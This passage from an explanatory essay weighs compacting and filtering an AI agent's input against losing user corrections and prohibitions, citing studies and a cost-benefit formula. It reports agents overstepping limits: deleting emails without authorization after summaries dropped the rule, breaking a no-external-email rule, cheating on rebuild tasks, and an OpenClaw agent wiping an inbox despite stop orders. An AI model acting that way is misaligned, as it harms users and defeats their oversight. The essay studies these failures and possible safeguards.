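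Anthropic has reported a larger effect from clearing old tool results, which improved search agents' performance on an internal test by 29%. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure, but outsiders can't check the test. The paper also cites Context-Folding, which did better than summarizing in earlier research on answering questions and searching the web. As Albayaydh and colleagues describe it, the agent opens a separate branch for a subtask and replaces that branch with a short summary when the subtask is done.

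Cutting input can also save money. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) tested coding agents that omitted older tool results. These agents cost half as much to run as agents with the full history. They solved about as many problems as agents that summarized their history, and sometimes slightly more. Combining the two methods cut costs by a further 7% compared with omitting results alone and 11% compared with summarizing alone. These savings are not evidence that the agents made fewer mistakes.

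Salle and colleagues tested newer models on tasks that take hours, such as reproducing a research paper's methods in code or rebuilding a program from scratch. They varied how much text could accumulate before compaction, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Early compaction should have improved results if clutter were causing many errors, but Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well at every setting. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, did worse with early compaction, scoring 0.38 out of 1 on the research-paper tasks at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 and above.

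This is some evidence that current agents don't need a short history to work well. However, the team used only three papers and ran each setting twice, so it could have missed a modest effect. Even the shortest setting allowed a great deal of text, and an agent with 10,000 tokens of carefully chosen context might behave differently.

The team also compared five ways of compacting at the 160,000-token setting, and none beat the ordinary method, in which the model summarizes its own work. Also clearing old tool results made little difference on the research papers. Removing the model's earlier reasoning before summarizing lowered GPT-5.4's score there from 0.59 to 0.43 but did not hurt Opus 4.6. Having the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summaries also lowered GPT-5.4 to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex from 0.38 to 0.18, again without hurting Opus. A developer who finds a cut harmless for one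 model therefore has to test it again before using it with another.

Cutting input can help much more against attackers, but it sometimes makes the agent worse at ordinary requests. AirGapAgent protected far more private data from outsiders who made up stories to get it, but it also gave fewer appropriate answers to ordinary questions. Task Shield stopped the most effective attack almost every time without lowering the share of ordinary tasks completed, perhaps because it leaves flagged text in the context. The tests and models differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

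### When the user's message never arrives

A queue that holds back a message the agent needs can do far more damage than these averages suggest. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to agents that never receive such a message in *When Users Change Their Mind*. They adapted 165 web tasks, such as shopping, finding routes on a map and managing code projects, so that the user's first request was wrong, was incomplete or contained an unwanted condition, and a later message corrected it.

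In the main test, the agent first carried out the original request to the end. The team then replayed the first 60% of that run, inserted the user's message, and let the agent continue. They judged both runs by what the user finally wanted. The agent had done the same work in both runs before the message, so comparing them shows how much difference the message made. The table shows how many of the 165 tasks each model completed with and without the message.

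| Model | Correction | Added detail | Withdrawn condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 → 89 | 22 → 91 | 50 → 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 → 68 | 22 → 73 | 43 → 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 → 61 | 14 → 63 | 29 → 62 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 3 → 43 | 19 → 49 | 27 → 49 |
| Qwen3 | 1 → 43 | 14 → 44 | 33 → 47 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 4 → 29 | 14 → 36 | 21 → 32 |

(In the paper's appendix, the captions for corrections and withdrawn conditions reverse two of the labels. The figures here follow the definitions in the main text, which fit the paper's charts.)

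Agents that never received a correction almost always failed, as expected, since they were working on the wrong request. Missing the withdrawal of a condition mattered less, because an agent can sometimes satisfy an unnecessary condition and still reach the right result.

The experiment can't show how often a real filter would cause such failures. The team designed every message to be necessary and checked each one by hand, so there were no unnecessary messages to hold back and restricting input could not have helped. A real user would send both kinds, and whether a filter helps could easily depend on the proportion of each.

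Even after receiving a correction, Opus 4.5 failed 76 of the 165 tasks. In one of the paper's examples, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University when the user told it to start from Randyland, a local art museum. The failing agent acknowledged the change but left the old starting point in the route form, so it reported the wrong times.

The message may even have done harm in some cases. Across the six models, agents completed 203 tasks without being told that a condition no longer applied, but failed 45 of those same tasks when they were told. Some of those failures may be due to chance, since a model can succeed in one run and fail in the next.

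When a task needed several messages, each one tended to help. Opus 4.5 completed 5% of these tasks with no messages, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. A filter that lets through most of the user's corrections can therefore leave the agent working on the wrong task.

A sterile cockpit rule would usually delay a message instead of discarding it. Zou and colleagues also varied when the message arrived. Sonnet 4.5 completed 47% of tasks when the message came 20% of the way through and 42% when it came 80% of the way through. Opus 4.5 completed 47% with the early message and 57% with the late one. Both models completed only about 14% without the message, so a late message was much better than none. Some caution is warranted because the same table lists identical results for two other models at three of the four positions.

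The delay did so little harm partly because an agent can often go back and change a web form, but can't often restore a deleted database.

### Prohibitions that compaction drops

An agent can also lose an instruction it has already received. On the program-rebuilding tasks, Salle and colleagues gave agents three rules: not to copy the original program, not to use the internet, and to write an original implementation. The rules appeared only in the first message, so after compaction the agent saw them only if the summary repeated them. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth about two. Later summaries drew on earlier ones, so an omitted rule could not easily return.

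The models had explicit instructions to include in each summary any constraints that should persist, but GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.7 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5. This difference between models may explain part of the rise over time, because most of the later summaries come from the models that compact most often.

The loss barely affected task scores. After compaction, an agent can usually work out what it is building by rereading the files it has written, but those files don't show what the user told it to avoid. The same pattern appeared in 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries that followed omitted 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. A trial of restricted input that measured only completed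 tasks would miss this kind of harm.

Losing the rules didn't explain the cheating the team saw, because agents that broke the rules started before their first compaction, when the rules were still in the context. The team suggests that an agent already breaking a rule may be less likely to include that rule in a summary.

Other experiments do connect a lost rule to a harmful action. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent running OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, but not to delete any until told. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, the team sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorize deletions, and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the rule, and in two of the 25 where the summary had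 kept it.

When the team restated the rule right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary had also changed the task to deleting promotional emails and spam. Restating a rule may not be enough if the summary presents the forbidden action as the task.

In a larger test, the team added a single rule to long conversations, and the summaries kept it only 17% of the time on average, compared with 81% of instructions in the real coding sessions. The test mostly used small or open models, and some of its histories combined more than a hundred unrelated conversations. Summaries of shorter histories kept the rule far more often, about 90% of the time in one dataset when the history was 10,000 tokens long. The team also tried a separate program that collected the rules and attached them to each summary. It preserved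 over 90% of them in every setting.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on nine tasks in which the model received a rule and, much later, a request to break it. One rule was never to email anyone outside the company. No model broke the rule while it was still in the context. After the context was compacted into a summary, the models broke the rule in 30% of runs, compared with 47% of runs in which they took the forbidden action without ever having received the rule. In the compacted runs that a judge examined, including some with hostile text, the models never broke a rule that remained in the summary, but they broke 38% of those that didn't.

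Compaction most affected rules specific to one company, such as a spending limit, raising violations by 50 percentage points. Violations of general safety rules, such as not deleting a production database, rose by 6 points, and models often follow these rules without being told. Losing a rule therefore does not always make the most dangerous actions more likely. But a migration agent could not guess a company-specific rule such as "don't switch the website before 6 p.m."

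Chen deliberately used very short summaries, so the 30% figure does not predict how an ordinary agent would do. As the limit on summary length fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. When the harness copied the rule back in after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens, violations fell to zero in the main test. The harness did not compact the system message, so rules there were also kept.

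Summer Yue blamed compaction when her OpenClaw agent deleted her emails. This looks like a real case of the same failure, though the cause isn't certain. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, but said she might have missed one.

Yue later reminded the agent of her rule and asked whether it remembered. It replied that it did and had violated the rule, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. Her message had just put the rule back into the context, so the agent would probably have answered similarly whether or not the rule had survived compaction. The inbox experiment shows that her explanation is plausible, but nobody has published the summary that her agent was working from.

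Copying prohibitions word for word would also help when an agent hands a critical phase to a fresh subagent, since the contract the agent writes for it is another kind of summary.

### When a restriction pays

A restriction pays when the harm it prevents by keeping out extraneous input exceeds the harm it causes by keeping out pertinent input. For messages that arrive during a critical phase, this condition is

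*n* × Δ*p* × *C* > *w* × *m* × *g* × *K*

On the left, *n* is the number of extraneous messages held back, Δ*p* is how much each would raise the chance of an error, and *C* is the harm from such an error. On the right, *w* is the chance that a needed warning arrives during the phase, and *m* is the chance that the filter holds it back. *K* is the harm the warning is about, and *g* is how much receiving the warning would lower the chance of that harm.

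Suppose five idle messages arrive during the migration's critical phase, and each raises the chance of a 100-hour mistake by 0.1 percentage points. Holding them all back saves an expected 5 × 0.001 × 100 = 0.5 hours. Suppose also that a warning about a different 100-hour mistake arrives in 2% of migrations, and that the agent would avoid half of these mistakes if warned. These numbers are invented, but one half is close to the effect of a correction on Opus 4.5, which completed 89 of 165 tasks with the correction and 4 without it.

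If the harness queues every input and the user can stop the agent only by sending it a message, every warning is delayed. The expected loss is then 0.02 × 1 × 0.5 × 100 = 1 hour, twice the time the restriction saves.

Now suppose the user has a stop button that works at any time because the harness carries out the command itself. In four out of five cases, somebody notices the danger and stops the agent, and checking and restarting take two hours. In the remaining case, the warning comes from a monitoring system while nobody is watching, or stopping halfway would do damage. The expected loss from holding warnings is then 0.02 × (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 100), or about 0.23 hours.

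| | No separate stop channel | Stop channel always open |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm prevented | 0.50 hours | 0.50 hours |
| Expected harm caused | 1.00 hours | 0.23 hours |
| Result of the restriction | Loses 0.50 hours | Saves 0.27 hours |
| Highest rate of warnings at which it pays | 1 in 100 migrations | About 1 in 23 migrations |

The calculation is slightly biased toward leaving inputs open, because it attributes all the two-hour delays to the restriction, even though a user might also stop an agent that receives every message.

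The stop channel has to work in practice. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that Yue twice ordered her agent to stop, using different words each time. Commenters told her afterwards that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". If people managed to stop the migration agent in only two out of five cases, the expected loss would rise to 0.62 hours and the restriction would no longer be worthwhile.

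The result depends just as much on how distractible the model is. If each idle message raised the chance of a mistake by 0.05 points instead of 0.1, the restriction would prevent only 0.25 hours of harm, barely more than the harm it causes even with an open stop channel. Nobody appears to have measured how much an ordinary off-task remark raises that chance during a dangerous step, so a developer would have to estimate it by testing.

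High stakes don't automatically favor a restriction. In the example without a stop channel, both kinds of mistake lose 100 hours. If they lost 1,000 hours instead, the restriction would still cause more harm (10 hours) than it prevented (5 hours). When *C* and *K* are equal, they cancel out, and the restriction helps only if idle messages cause more errors than the held warnings would have prevented. Aviation's rule relies on the danger of takeoff and landing, but that danger also makes a missed warning more harmful.

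A longer phase doesn't clearly strengthen the case for or against cutting input, since it brings both more unimportant messages and more warnings. But it can delay a warning for longer. If the phase lasts two minutes, a held warning may still be useful when the agent receives it, while after two hours the damage may be beyond repair.

Improving the filter changes the result more than changing the length of the phase does. Suppose a second model sorts the messages and lets through nine out of ten warnings, but also half of the idle messages. Without a stop channel, the restriction would then prevent 0.25 hours of harm and cause 0.1 hours. The filter can let through many idle messages and the restriction will still prevent more harm than it causes, as long as the filter rarely holds back a warning.
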